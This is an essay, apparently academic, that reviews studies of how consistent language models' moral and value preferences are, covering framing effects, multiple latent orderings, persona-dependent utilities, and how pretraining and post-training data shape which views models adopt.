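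*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) is a better test of whether contested questions make models inconsistent. It presents each of 657 moral scenarios in two versions. In one scenario, a driver has hit a deer, which is suffering. In the first version, a friend will put the deer down if the driver asks, and the model must say whether to ask. In the second, the friend is about to put it down, and the model must say whether to stop them. A model that answers "no" both times leaves the deer alive in the first version and lets it die in the second.

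Lee and colleagues found the contested scenarios by having a language model answer as a utilitarian, a Kantian, an Aristotelian, a care ethicist (who starts from responsibilities within relationships) and a contractualist (who looks for principles that nobody could reasonably reject). They kept the 218 scenarios in which at least one role favoured an outcome in both versions and another opposed it in both. They then tested eight models without assigning them roles. On average, these models answered "no" to both versions in about 30 per cent of the contested scenarios and 12 per cent of the rest.

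This supports inherited fragmentation better than the ladders do, because it has far more cases and a measure of disagreement that the researchers fixed in advance. Utilitarian, Kantian and Aristotelian premises are also the kind that MacIntyre calls incommensurable. However, the roles may disagree on any hard scenario, whatever makes it hard. A model that is close to indifferent may default to inaction, just as GPT-4o defaulted to the letter "A" when choosing between $3,000 and a car.

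The same study suggests that coherence increases with scale. The share of contested scenarios in which the model favoured the same outcome in both versions rose from 44 per cent for the smaller of two Google Gemma 3 models to 66 per cent for the larger. It rose from 46 to 84 per cent for Llama 3.1 and from 64 to 82 per cent for Alibaba's Qwen3.5. Lee and colleagues warn that three pairs of models do not establish a general law. Still, if larger models were simply better at reproducing contradictions in the corpus, the share should have fallen.

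### Order, wording and the choice of options

Many other studies have found that models' moral answers depend on how a question is presented. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" was enough to change the answers. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gave five models 180 survey questions and changed only the order of the answers or whether the model had to reply with a number or in words. The average shift in the models' answers was often larger than the typical difference between countries in people's answers to the same questions.

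The number of options also affects models' choices. *From Stability to Inconsistency* (Jotautaitė, Phuong and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to write 1,079 moral dilemmas, each with up to six actions that appeal to different values: care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. It offered models the actions one at a time, in pairs, in threes and all together. When all six were available, every model tested most often chose care and fairness and rarely chose loyalty or sanctity. But GPT-4o agreed with the sanctity action fairly often when it was the only one offered, and Llama 3 70B often chose authority from a list yet rejected it when it was offered alone.

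GPT-4o's answers may be consistent, since a person can approve of an action and still prefer five others. Llama's are harder to defend because it often picked the action it would otherwise refuse, though even this makes sense if every option was bad. Jotautaitė and colleagues found GPT-4o the most consistent model and Llama 3 70B the least, and expected models to become more coherent over time.

Wu, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Staircase of Ethics*, found a similar mix of stable and shifting preferences. They gave nine models 3,302 dilemmas that become more serious over five stages. In one, a person who desperately needs money finds a wallet, and then a man with a knife demands it. Every model kept favouring or avoiding nearly all the same values at every stage, and preferences about care were the steadiest. The strength of the preferences shifted, though, and some models that had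 favoured sanctity came to avoid it. The study also found non-transitive preferences between values. Because different pairs of values were compared in different dilemmas, some of this non-transitivity may come from differences between the dilemmas.

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) gives the clearest account of why wording matters so much. Huang put 20 well-known dilemmas, such as assisted dying and sacrificing one person to save others, to ten recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, in 1.35 million trials. A consistent model that says "yes" to "Do you approve?" should say "no" to "Do you oppose?" Claude Sonnet 4.5, without reasoning, tended to say "no" to both. Most of this came from a bias towards the word "no", and the rest from a bias towards whichever answer came last.

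Huang had the models rate how acceptable each course of action was, using several scales and wordings, and the ratings of a given dilemma agreed closely. The models also answered consistently when they could state their decision in their own words. Wording and order had large effects on dilemmas where a model rated the two options almost equally, and almost none where it rated one clearly higher. Neither a model's size nor its release date predicted which biases it had or how strong they were.

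These results count against the simplest form of inherited fragmentation, in which a model contradicts itself because its sources do. The models had fairly stable views on contested dilemmas, but yes-or-no questions distorted them. The ladders may have the same problem, since the model could answer only "A" or "B". However, Huang changed the question but not the story, and none of these studies redescribed an outcome in the terms of a rival moral tradition.

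Offering a neutral answer can also change the results. Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison behind Mazeika and colleagues' claim that GPT-4o values lives in some countries more than others. When the model had to lean one way, it favoured some countries. When it could also answer "no preference", it gave that answer for every pair among the 11 countries tested. Khan and colleagues did not vary the number of lives at stake, so they could not check whether the model would still answer "no preference" when one option saved more people.

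*Mind the Gap* (2026) measured how well the values that 24 models endorsed in the abstract matched their forced choices in concrete scenarios. The match improved when the models could give neutral answers about the abstract values, apparently because this removed weak preferences. When they could also give neutral answers about the scenarios, many of them answered "Depends" or "Equal Preference" so consistently that the match disappeared. Some of those answers may reflect real gaps in the models' preferences, and others may come from a trained habit of avoiding controversy.

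### Judgements in dollars

A model can rank options consistently but be inconsistent about how much better one is than another. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested for this by giving six models a description of what someone wants from a flight, an apartment or a hotel room and asking for prices. Suppose a model estimates that the person would pay at most $400 for flight A and $300 for flight B. If both cost $250, B would have to be $100 cheaper for the person to be indifferent between them. If the model says $40 when asked directly for that discount, no single dollar scale fits all three answers.

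Ford and colleagues found the best-fitting scale for each of nine sets of questions and tested whether the remaining errors were larger than chance would produce. The errors were larger in all nine sets for five models, and in four sets for Qwen 3.6 27B. The typical error was between 1.6 and 6.1 per cent of the price for flights and apartments, and between 19 and 45 per cent for hotels. Depending on the model, two ways of estimating the same difference in value disagreed by more than chance in 42 to 88 per cent of comparisons, but implied opposite choices in only 2 to 12.5 per cent. The order of the options was therefore mostly consistent, but the sizes of the differences in value between them were not.

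The models were estimating another person's preferences, so the study doesn't show what they would choose themselves. But it is a useful control for the moral tests. Choosing a hotel room doesn't involve rival moral traditions, and models still fail a demanding test of coherence there. So when they fail such a test about religion or freedom, that alone is no reason to blame a fragmented morality. People's stated prices also shift with how a question is asked, and Ford and colleagues have not yet run their test on people.

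### How few cycles and failed ladders can both occur

Low cycle rates and failed ladders are compatible because they measure different things. The cycle rate comes from triples drawn at random from a list that includes both a kayak and a devastating asteroid. Most outcomes on the list are so far apart in value that a rough sense of good and bad news is enough to order them. A ladder compares seven closely spaced outcomes with the same statement, so it tests the fine detail of the ordering.

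A very crude chooser shows how far apart the two results can be. Suppose it sorts 500 outcomes into five equal grades, from terrible to wonderful, and always prefers the higher grade. Within a grade, it makes an arbitrary choice for each pair and sticks to it. A cycle can occur only if all three outcomes have the same grade. About 4 per cent of triples meet that condition and a quarter of those are cycles, so the cycle rate is just under 1 per cent. The best single scale would predict about 90 per cent of the choices that were not used to fit it. Both figures are close to those that Mazeika and colleagues report for their most capable models.

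If all seven steps of a ladder have the same grade, this chooser's curve is flat against a statement from another grade, so it passes. Against a statement from the same grade, its seven choices are arbitrary, and only 8 of the 128 possible patterns pass by never falling. If the statements are spread evenly over the grades, about 81 per cent of its curves pass, slightly more than for Opus 4.6. This chooser has no preference on most of what MacIntyre's egalitarian and libertarian argue over, because both would put their rival health systems somewhere in the middle.

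Real models are not this crude. They order the steps of a ladder almost perfectly when the steps are presented together, which suggests that they can detect a small improvement without carrying it over to other comparisons. The average pass rate of 59.5 per cent is also lower than 81 per cent. But a ladder has six chances to fail, so a curve with only an 8 per cent chance of falling at each step passes about 60 per cent of the time. Errors at that rate would hardly show up in a random sample of triples, especially if most of them occur near a tie, as Huang's results suggest.

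It is harder to say whether the list hides inconsistent preferences about contested morality in particular. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) checked this in seven recent models by fitting a separate scale to each contested topic, so that easy comparisons involving outcomes like the asteroid could not raise the score. The scales predicted 92.1 per cent of new choices between policies and 98.6 per cent of those about religion, so the low score for religion on a shared scale does not mean that models choose erratically about it. By comparison, *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* found that between 95.7 and 100 per cent of triples were transitive in ordinary economic choices.

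The policy result weakens but doesn't remove the objection that models look coherent only because the outcomes they rank are uncontroversial. A model that always sided with one political party would also rank policies consistently. To test whether disagreement in the sources causes failures, researchers would need ladders on contested and uncontested topics that are equally close to the statements they are compared with. If the contested ladders still failed more often, closeness could not explain the difference, and there would be much stronger evidence that models inherit a fragmented morality than eight ladders can provide.

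## Whether one ordering or several lie behind a model's answers

A mixture of orderings does not always produce preference cycles, so a low cycle rate does not show that a model has only one ordering. The rates at which options win can be more informative.

### A mixture with no cycles

Take the three health-care arrangements again: public only (A), public with private practice alongside (B), and private only (C). Suppose a model follows the equality ranking, A, B, C, in 60 per cent of its answers. It follows the patients' choice ranking, B, C, A, in 25 per cent, and the thrift ranking, C, A, B, in the other 15. Its forced choices then look like this:

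- A beats B 75 per cent of the time (equality and thrift).
- B beats C 85 per cent of the time (equality and patients' choice).
- A beats C 60 per cent of the time (equality alone).

The majorities give the order A, B, C with no cycle, although the same three rankings produced Condorcet's paradox when their shares were more equal. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these rates also ranks A first and C last, so it correctly predicts the winner of every pair, which is all that Mazeika and colleagues' test on fresh choices required. But it predicts rates of 59, 69 and 76 per cent, each 16 points from the actual rate.

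A beats C only 60 per cent of the time, which suggests that more than one ordering lies behind the answers. If they came from one ordering with noise, A and C would be further apart than either is from B, so A should beat C most often of all. Strong stochastic transitivity requires a rate of at least 85 per cent here. The rate is lower because patients' choice and thrift, which disagree about A and B, both rank C above A.

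Mixtures have a limit of their own. In this example, only 25 per cent of answers come from rankings with B above A, and only 15 per cent from rankings with C above B. The other 60 per cent must come from rankings that put A above B and B above C, and these all put A above C. So no mixture with the same first two rates could have A beating C less than 60 per cent of the time. The general condition is

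P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

According to *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*, a set of choice rates over up to five options can come from a mixture of rankings exactly when every triple meets this condition. With the first two rates fixed at 75 and 85 per cent, the third narrows down the explanation:

| How often A beats C | Simplest explanation available |
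|---|---|
| 85 per cent or more | One ordering, with the same noise for every option |
| 75 to 85 per cent | One ordering, with more noise for some options than others |
| 60 to 75 per cent | Several orderings |
| 50 to 60 per cent | No mixture of orderings fits, though there is no cycle |
| Below 50 per cent | No mixture of orderings fits, and there is a cycle |

The second row matters because the Thurstone model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted gives each outcome its own variance. Such a model can violate strong stochastic transitivity even with a single ordering. But if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A must still beat C at least as often as the lower of those two rates.

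### Seven models and four kinds of question

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Aviral Chawla, William Thompson and Jean-Gabriel Young of the University of Vermont looked for several orderings in seven open models with 7 to 35 billion parameters. Each model compared 50 items in each of four tasks. In the two judgement tasks, it chose which of two jokes was funnier or which of two people a runaway car should kill. The people came from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about self-driving cars, and differed in age, sex, profession and whether they were crossing legally. In the two factual tasks, it chose which of two US cities has more people or which of two radioactive isotopes has the longer half-life.

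Fifty items form 1,225 pairs. The models received each pair in both orders and under four wordings, with randomly chosen letters as labels, and answered every version several times.

The researchers first tested whether a single ordering could explain the answers, assuming only that the larger the gap between two items' average win rates, the more often the higher item should win. They fitted the best curve of that kind, simulated 1,000 sets of answers from it, and compared how far the real and simulated win rates fell short of strong stochastic transitivity. The real answers fell further short in nearly every combination of model and task, even when they analysed each wording and each order separately. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, for example, preferred to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, and the executive over an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman over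 the athlete.

This rules out a single ordering with the same independent noise for every item, as in the Bradley-Terry model and the simplest Thurstone model. A single ordering could still fit if some items are noisier than others. Some of the excess could therefore come from people whose descriptions give a model reasons both to favor and to disfavor them, such as an executive who is crossing legally.

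Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture of up to five orderings. In their model, each ordering k has a weight π_k, a score θ for every item, and a probability α_k of simply tossing a coin. The probability of picking item i over item j is

P(i over j) = Σ_k π_k × [ α_k/2 + (1 − α_k) × e^(θ_ik) / ( e^(θ_ik) + e^(θ_jk) ) ]

Suppose a model uses one ordering 70 per cent of the time and another 30 per cent, and under either it chooses by coin toss in a tenth of cases. If i would win 90 per cent of the time on the first ordering's scores alone and 20 per cent on the second's, the coin tosses change these figures to 86 and 23 per cent. Overall, i wins 0.7 × 86 + 0.3 × 23, or about 67 per cent of the time.

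The researchers summarized each fit by its *effective number* of orderings, exp(−Σ π_k ln π_k), where π_k is the weight on ordering k. Two equally weighted orderings count as 2, and a 90–10 split counts as about 1.4. The worked example, with weights of 60, 25 and 15 per cent, comes to 2.55. In the table, an asterisk marks fits that did not converge properly.

| | Moral Machine | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
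|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 3.49* | 4.86 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 1.88 | 3.03 | 4.48 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 2.97* |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 1.64* | 2.99 | 4.08 |
| Human answers | 2.57 | – | – | – |

On simulated data, the method recovered up to four orderings well but did worse with five. DeepSeek-R1's score of 4.89 in the table is close to the maximum of five, so it may mean only that no small number of orderings fits. Gemma 4's score of 1.00 on the Moral Machine doesn't mean that one ordering explains its answers, because the model failed the test for a single ordering there too, by about 3 percentage points per triple. A model that firmly prefers A to B, B to C and C to A fits neither one ordering nor a mixture.

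Adding orderings makes any model's answers easier to fit, so the researchers hid a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted them from the rest. The mixture matched or beat a single Bradley-Terry ordering in most cases, with the largest gains on half-lives and the Moral Machine. Gains on cities and jokes were small or absent. The researchers say this is because one ordering almost suffices for those two tasks, but that is hard to reconcile with their counts of 4.86 orderings for OLMo 3 on cities and 3.12 for Gemma 4 on jokes.

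### Adopting the largest outlook

The human answers to the Moral Machine split into three orderings. The largest, with 59 per cent of the weight, ranks children and pregnant women above executives and criminals. The second, with 26 per cent, roughly reverses this and favours doctors, executives and people who obey the law. The researchers do not characterize the third, which has the remaining 15 per cent. Because the method pools everyone's answers, these are shares of comparisons rather than of people, and they can't show whether a given person sticks to one ordering.

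Gemma 4's single ordering resembles the most common of the three human orderings, with a rank correlation of 0.68, where 1 would mean identical rankings. It has almost no correlation with the least common one. If this is a case of imposed unification, Gemma 4 may have adopted the majority's ordering instead of averaging all three.

Adopting the majority's ranking can give a different result from combining everyone's rankings. Suppose 59 per cent of people rank three options A, B, C and the other 41 per cent rank them B, C, A. The majority's ranking puts A first. A Borda count, which gives two points for each first place and one for each second, puts B first, with an average of 1.41 points to A's 1.18. Some people hold the majority's ranking and can give reasons for it, which may not be true of a Borda ranking. The majority's ranking is therefore less groundless in MacIntyre's sense, though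 the minority still has no reason to accept it.

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) shows how post-training could have this effect. Developers usually train a model towards high reward while penalizing it for moving away from its starting point, with β setting the strength of the penalty. For a question with two possible answers, Slocum and colleagues prove that the optimal model gives each answer a probability proportional to its original probability times p^(1/β), where p is the share of raters who prefer that answer. β is typically between 0.01 and 0.1. If 80 per cent of raters prefer an answer that the starting model was no more likely to give than the alternative, then with β at 0.1 the trained model gives that answer 99.9999 per cent of the time. If 59 per cent prefer it, the trained model gives it about 97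 per cent of the time.

This is consistent with the result that reward learning ranks answers by Borda count, which for two answers is the same as majority rule. With more answers, the Borda count determines which one gets the highest reward, and later training makes the model strongly favour that answer even when its lead is narrow. In the earlier example, with shares of 40, 35 and 25 per cent, B's fitted score was only slightly higher than A's, but with β at 0.01 that gap would make B nearly 800 times as likely as A if the two started out equally likely. A model's confidence is therefore a poor guide to how many of its raters agreed.

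It is still uncertain whether Gemma 4 adopted the majority's outlook. Most of the human answers come from the majority ordering, so an average of all three orderings would probably resemble it too. A better test would use only the pairs on which the majority ordering and the pooled human ranking disagree, and check which one Gemma 4 follows. Its developers may also have written guidelines that favour the vulnerable, and these might explain the resemblance regardless of how many people held each view. Whatever unified Gemma 4's moral choices did not have the same effect on its preferences among jokes.

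Post-training does not always make a model's choices more consistent. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (2025) reports that ten versions of Llama 2 and 3 generally made transitive choices, and that only post-trained versions violated transitivity.

Finding a single ordering in a model's answers doesn't show what happened to the others. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 towards one side of each of six cultural disagreements, such as individualism against collectivism, and tested them on new questions. When trained on example answers, the models soon picked the trained side on nearly every question that came without instructions. At first they could still answer from the other side when told to, but they lost this ability with more training, mostly because they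 could no longer tell which answer belonged to that side. Training them only to recognize the two sides restored much of the ability and barely changed their default answers.

Dierking and colleagues made their training deliberately one-sided, whereas developers normally combine many aims. But the results show that, of two models with the same default ordering, one may still be able to reason as an adherent of a rival tradition would, while the other can no longer identify what that tradition recommends.

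### Whether the orderings are moral traditions

Chawla and colleagues suggest that on moral questions the orderings represent "coherent but distinct systems of value". They describe a language model as a "parliament of thoughts" whose weighted perspectives produce each answer. If so, a model would inherit a fragmented morality almost literally, answering from one of MacIntyre's rival traditions and then another.

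The factual tasks are the main difficulty. Denver's size is a matter of fact, and it is the 19th largest US city, yet DeepSeek-R1 ranks it third in two orderings, which together have 41 per cent of the weight, and 41st in its main one. The researchers call this structured confusion, meaning that the model makes persistent mistakes about particular items. They think models have several orderings on moral questions because of value pluralism, and on factual questions because of confusion. But the method produces the same kind of output in both cases, and the counts don't show which explanation applies, so a model might also be confused about executives.

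The meaning of an ordering can help in judging whether it lies behind a model's answers. The two largest human orderings are recognizable moral outlooks, but one of Gemma 3's two orderings saves pregnant women and sacrifices children in strollers, a combination that fits no familiar moral tradition. The researchers acknowledge that they have no independent evidence for the orderings and suggest checking them against models' written reasoning or internal activations.

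They also acknowledge that correlated noise could explain the results. Suppose a model has one ordering but gives slightly more weight to social status in some answers than in others. The scores of doctors and executives would then rise and fall together. This would affect some pairs much more than others, and the win rates could look like a mixture of an outlook that favours status and one that does not. Whether this counts as one outlook or two may depend partly on how it is described, but a slight change of emphasis is a much smaller difference than a clash between traditions.

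Win rates alone also can't identify a mixture completely. A model that ranks its options A, B, C half the time and C, B, A the other half picks each option in every pair 50 per cent of the time, just as it would if it chose at random. Chawla and colleagues fitted their mixture to separate answers, so they do not know whether a model keeps to one ordering from one answer to the next. Asking about many pairs in a single conversation could show this. If the model were drawing on a tradition, one egalitarian answer should make further egalitarian answers more likely, although the model might also just be staying consistent with its earlier answer.

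The researchers fitted the mixture to answers from all four wordings and both option orders together, so an ordering that appeared only under one wording or one option order would also count as a separate component.

The order in which options are presented may often change how a model ranks moral principles. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which of two acts was morally worse. Each act violated one of seven principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority or sanctity. In one pair, a student copies a classmate's exam answers and a boy throws rocks at cows. The researchers compared all 21 pairs of principles in six sets of acts of decreasing severity, and presented each pair in both orders. Swapping the order changed the ranking of the principles, or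 the pattern of violations, in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and set. In one of Grok's sets, physical cruelty went from the worst violation to the second least bad.

Wasson and colleagues read the probabilities that the models gave to the two answers instead of asking each question repeatedly. They tested 60 sets in three ways. In 36 sets, or 60 per cent, the majority choices followed a single ranking. Random choices would do that only 0.24 per cent of the time, so the models' choices were fairly orderly. But only 8 sets followed a ranking with at least 90 per cent probability on every pair, and 6 of those came from GPT-5.2. Only 13 sets, or 22 per cent, could have come from a mixture of rankings.

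The last result bears on the parliament of thoughts, because every set of rates that the formula of Chawla and colleagues can produce could also come from a mixture of rankings. This is because Bradley-Terry choices and coin tosses are equivalent to drawing rankings at random. The formula therefore could not have reproduced the other 47 sets exactly, however many orderings it included. But part of the failure may be trivial. If a model prefers A to B 99 per cent of the time, B to C 99 per cent of the time and A to C 97 per cent of the time, it fails the mixture test by one percentage point, although it clearly ranks A above B and B above C. More sets would probably pass a test that allowed for small errors. The models also had to answer without reasoning first.

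Averaging hid most of this. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's twelve sets, four of the five models passed both the single-ranking test and the mixture test. All four ranked violations of physical care as the worst and violations of loyalty as the least bad, much as people do. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking did not match the ranking from any individual set. An average of mixtures is always a mixture, so averaging can turn a failure on the mixture test into a pass, but not the reverse. Researchers who find a mixture in pooled answers should therefore check that the unpooled answers also fit one.

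It is unclear how far these findings apply to the strongest models, because the seven models in the mixture study are small compared with the leading commercial systems. GPT-5.2 was the most orderly of the five models that Wasson and colleagues tested, following a single ranking in 10 of its 12 sets. This fits the idea that capable models settle on one ordering, but it is only one model, and its ranking held up in only 3 of 6 cases when the options swapped places.

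### Orderings that come with a persona

A mixture draws an ordering at random, but a model's ordering can also change with the character it is playing. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of this in Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B. The researchers had each model choose which of two tasks to carry out, from a pool of 6,000 that included maths problems, coding, fiction and harmful requests, and fitted a utility to each task.

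They then repeated this on Gemma with prompts that gave the model a persona, such as a mathematician who dislikes anything without a right answer, a slacker who avoids effort, or an evil character who enjoys cruelty. The utilities changed a great deal. The evil persona's utilities had a correlation of −0.15 with those of the default Assistant, the character the model plays when it gets no instructions. Only one pair of personas had a correlation above 0.5.

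The researchers also tested whether each persona has its own machinery for preferences. They trained a linear probe on the model's activations to predict the Assistant's utilities, and it predicted them accurately on new tasks (a correlation of 0.87 in Gemma). They then applied the same probe while the model played the evil persona. If the probe had learned only what the Assistant likes, its predictions should have correlated with the evil persona's utilities at about −0.15. The actual correlation was 0.24. For all 42 ordered pairs of seven personas, a probe trained on one persona predicted the other's preferences better than the first persona's own utilities did.

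The probe seems to measure something like "good, by the standards of the current persona". It scored benign answers above harmful ones when the model played the Assistant, but the order reversed when the model played the evil character. The order did not reverse for a similar probe on a separate model that only encodes the content of text. Gilg and colleagues could also control Gemma's choice between two tasks by adding the probe's direction to its activations for one task and subtracting it for the other. Averaged over six personas, this moved the chance of choosing a task from about 5 to 95 per cent.

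So saying that a model has a single utility function is a simplification. When experimenters ask for choices without giving the model a persona, they measure the Assistant's preferences. These are fairly stable. Telling Gemma that it was a helpful assistant produced almost the same utilities as telling it nothing. But the same model can produce other orderings on request, and each may be as consistent as the Assistant's. The rival outlooks in a training corpus could therefore survive as a set of characters, each with its own ordering, while post-training determines which one answers by default.

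Gilg and colleagues examined the probes' errors for signs supporting the view that a single agent with its own preferences underlies all the personas. If the Assistant were that agent, the errors of probes trained on other personas should lean towards its preferences. They leaned mostly towards those of the persona each probe was trained on. After the researchers allowed for that and for the persona being tested, the predictions were no closer to the Assistant's preferences than to those of several other personas.

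These personas have different tastes in tasks, and most of the differences are not moral. A more relevant experiment would give a model an egalitarian persona and then a libertarian one, and have each rank the same policies. If each ranking were consistent and the probe worked for both, the two personas would be much like MacIntyre's two disputants, sharing a sense that some things are better than others but not a ranking. The model would still need some way to choose between the personas, and the probe would not provide a reason for choosing either.

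Personas may not share a representation of preferences in larger models. When the researchers trained a sadistic character into the weights of Qwen 3.5 122B, a probe for the Assistant was almost useless for predicting the sadist's preferences (−0.10), and a probe for the sadist did no better on the Assistant's (0.05). The same direction also failed to steer Qwen's choices as it had steered Gemma's. They suggest that a smaller model may represent different personas' preferences in the same space, while a larger one keeps them apart. In that case, a large model's choices could be consistent because its orderings interfere with each other less, even though they haven't merged into one.

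## Where the ordering comes from and whether it is arbitrary

Critics who call the preference ordering of a model's default Assistant arbitrary could mean that it depends on how much text each tradition contributed, on the rule that combined the sources, or on chance differences between training runs. They could also mean that none of the sources would accept the reasons for it. Studies that compare models, or train them on controlled mixtures of opinion, provide some evidence on each of these claims.

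### Why larger models' preferences grow alike

Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models have more consistent utilities, and that these utilities are also more alike across models. The cosine similarity between two models' utilities, which is 1 when the two lists are proportional and 0 when they are unrelated, rose with the models' MMLU accuracy. The researchers also grouped each model with the four closest to it in accuracy and found that the utilities for each outcome varied less within the more accurate groups. They call this *utility convergence* and suspect that it comes from pretraining on overlapping data. Larger models' internal representations of the world tend to become more alike, and the researchers think the way they value outcomes may too.

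Some of the convergence may arise only because larger models are more consistent. Suppose all models had the same underlying utilities and differed only in noise. If noise made up 40 per cent of the variance in small models' fitted utilities and 5 per cent in large models', the correlation would be about 0.6 between two small models and about 0.95 between two large ones. Similarity would rise with scale even though the models' values were the same. The outcomes also include many that almost everyone agrees on, such as the asteroid.

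The 150 policy proposals are a better test, because people disagree about them. Mazeika and colleagues compared the models' utilities for these policies with those of more than 30 politicians and party averages, which Llama 3.3 70B simulated. The main difference among the utilities was between left and right, and most of the models were close together. They relate this to earlier reports that models lean left. Models therefore seem to agree on at least some contested questions, although the comparison with politicians depends on how accurately Llama simulated them.

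If the corpus explains the convergence, it is less clear what the researchers mean when they say that models' values go beyond parroting the biases in their training data. Both claims can be true if parroting means repeating a view that some writer held. In the health-care example, a Borda count combined three traditions into the ranking B, A, C, which none of them holds, so a model that adopted it would not be parroting in this sense. But once the rule is fixed, the ranking depends only on how the three traditions rank the options and on their shares of the text.

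A model's values can go beyond parroting and still depend on whose writing is most common in its training data. Mazeika and colleagues accept that the convergence could be seen as a training data bias, and reply that utilities have much more structure than ordinary biases and can guide what a model does. That is a good reason to care about utilities, but it doesn't make the ordering any less dependent on the training data.

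### What models have learned before post-training

The most direct test of the pretraining explanation would be to measure base models' preferences, but this is hard to do. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, gave survey questions to three base models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The models picked the first option on at least 94.9 per cent of the questions. The researchers concluded that these answers were not preferences, because the models had never learned the answer format. The ladder study scored a base model, but not in the same way as its assistant version, so the two scores are hard to compare.

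Researchers can avoid the format problem by examining a base model's activations. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* used linear probes to find directions in the activations of three small base models that correspond to six moral concerns, including care, fairness and authority. The study traced the pretraining of one model and found that the relations between these directions took shape early. It also trained probes on dilemmas that set two concerns against each other. In a conflict between care and authority, for example, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours more agony. The direction for a dilemma overlapped with the directions for its two concerns 2.7 times as much as with those of a mismatched pair, but most of the dilemma's direction was specific to the conflict.

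The paper concludes that the model represents the moral tension, "not a pre-resolved judgment". This fits the argument that pretraining teaches a model what people disagree about without settling the disagreement. However, the models tested had at most about 7 billion parameters, and a probe can't show which side a model would choose.

### Training on controlled mixtures of opinion

Liu and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on whether a model's preferences depend on the proportions of its training text. They took questions from Pew Research Center opinion surveys and compared two groups of respondents at a time, divided by political party, education or religion. They kept only the questions on which the groups' most common answers differed, which left 200 for party, 156 for education and 104 for religion. For each division, they then built eleven corpora in which the first group's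 share of the answers rose from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of ten.

The researchers post-trained the three base models on these corpora, starting with *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Some models then went through *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. Others went through GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that rewards a model for answers that are better than its other attempts at the same question. The rest went through both, in either order.

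Liu and colleagues measured each model's leaning as the share of its answers that matched the first group, out of all those that matched either group. *Amplification* is how much further this share is from 50 per cent than the corpus's share was. If 70 per cent of the corpus gives Democrats' answers and the trained model gives them 85 per cent of the time, the amplification is 15 points. If the model gives them 60 per cent of the time, the amplification is −10 points, meaning the model's answers are less imbalanced than the corpus.

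The results depended on whether the training had covered a question. For each covered question, the training included 25 reworded versions. All the models amplified the imbalance on covered questions, however the researchers divided the respondents. Counting only a model's most likely answer would cause amplification even if the model had learned a 70–30 split perfectly, because it would side with the larger group every time. But the amplification remained when the researchers used the models' full probabilities.

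Supervised fine-tuning alone caused strong amplification, which is surprising because, like pretraining, it trains a model to match the proportions in its data. Evidently a model can still overshoot them. This makes it less certain that pretraining preserves the spread of opinion, although fine-tuning on a few hundred survey questions is very different from pretraining on trillions of tokens.

On the uncovered questions, which the models had not seen in any form, they still leaned towards the group with more answers in the corpus. For example, a model that learned Democrats' answers to some questions gave more Democratic answers to others. The effect was smaller and mostly levelled off once one group had more than 70 per cent of the corpus, and on average the models were less one-sided than their training data. The models may have inferred what kind of person would give the answers in their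 corpus, much as a model takes on a persona, but the study did not test this.

When the models reasoned before answering, their agreement with each group came close to that group's share of the corpus, even on covered questions. Reasoning removed the exaggeration, but their answers still depended on the corpus.

These results strongly support the claim that the amount of text on each side can determine which side a model takes. They also count against the idea that training leads models towards coherent moral truths, since changing the mixture of text should then have made little difference. A sceptic could reply that surveys about party and religion are a poor place to look for moral truth, that these models were small, and that the researchers chose the questions because the groups disagreed. The experiment also doesn't show that the models have a ranking of goods, because a model can side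 with a group without having one.

### Which stage of training matters more

Models can pick up opinions from ordinary post-training data, even though developers do not set out to teach them. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) repeatedly tested versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 during post-training on 550 questions about topics such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting, opposing or neutral.

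Supervised fine-tuning changed the models' positions early. Training the 3-billion-parameter Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots, raised the probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 38 points, mostly in the first tenth of training. Training the same model on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, raised neutral answers by 1 point and supportive answers by 15. These shifts matched the leanings of the data, since 72 per cent of the relevant examples in WildChat were neutral and 67 per cent of those in Alpaca were supportive. Developers use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, not to teach them a view on immigration.

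Bhatia and colleagues say that the next stage, training on preferences between answers, rarely changed these positions, because the preferred and rejected answers in two popular datasets tend to express the same values and differ in style. But some changes were substantial. On climate change, one method made supportive answers 27 points more likely and another 20 points, both larger than the effect of Alpaca on immigration. A safer conclusion is that supervised fine-tuning usually mattered more in these experiments.

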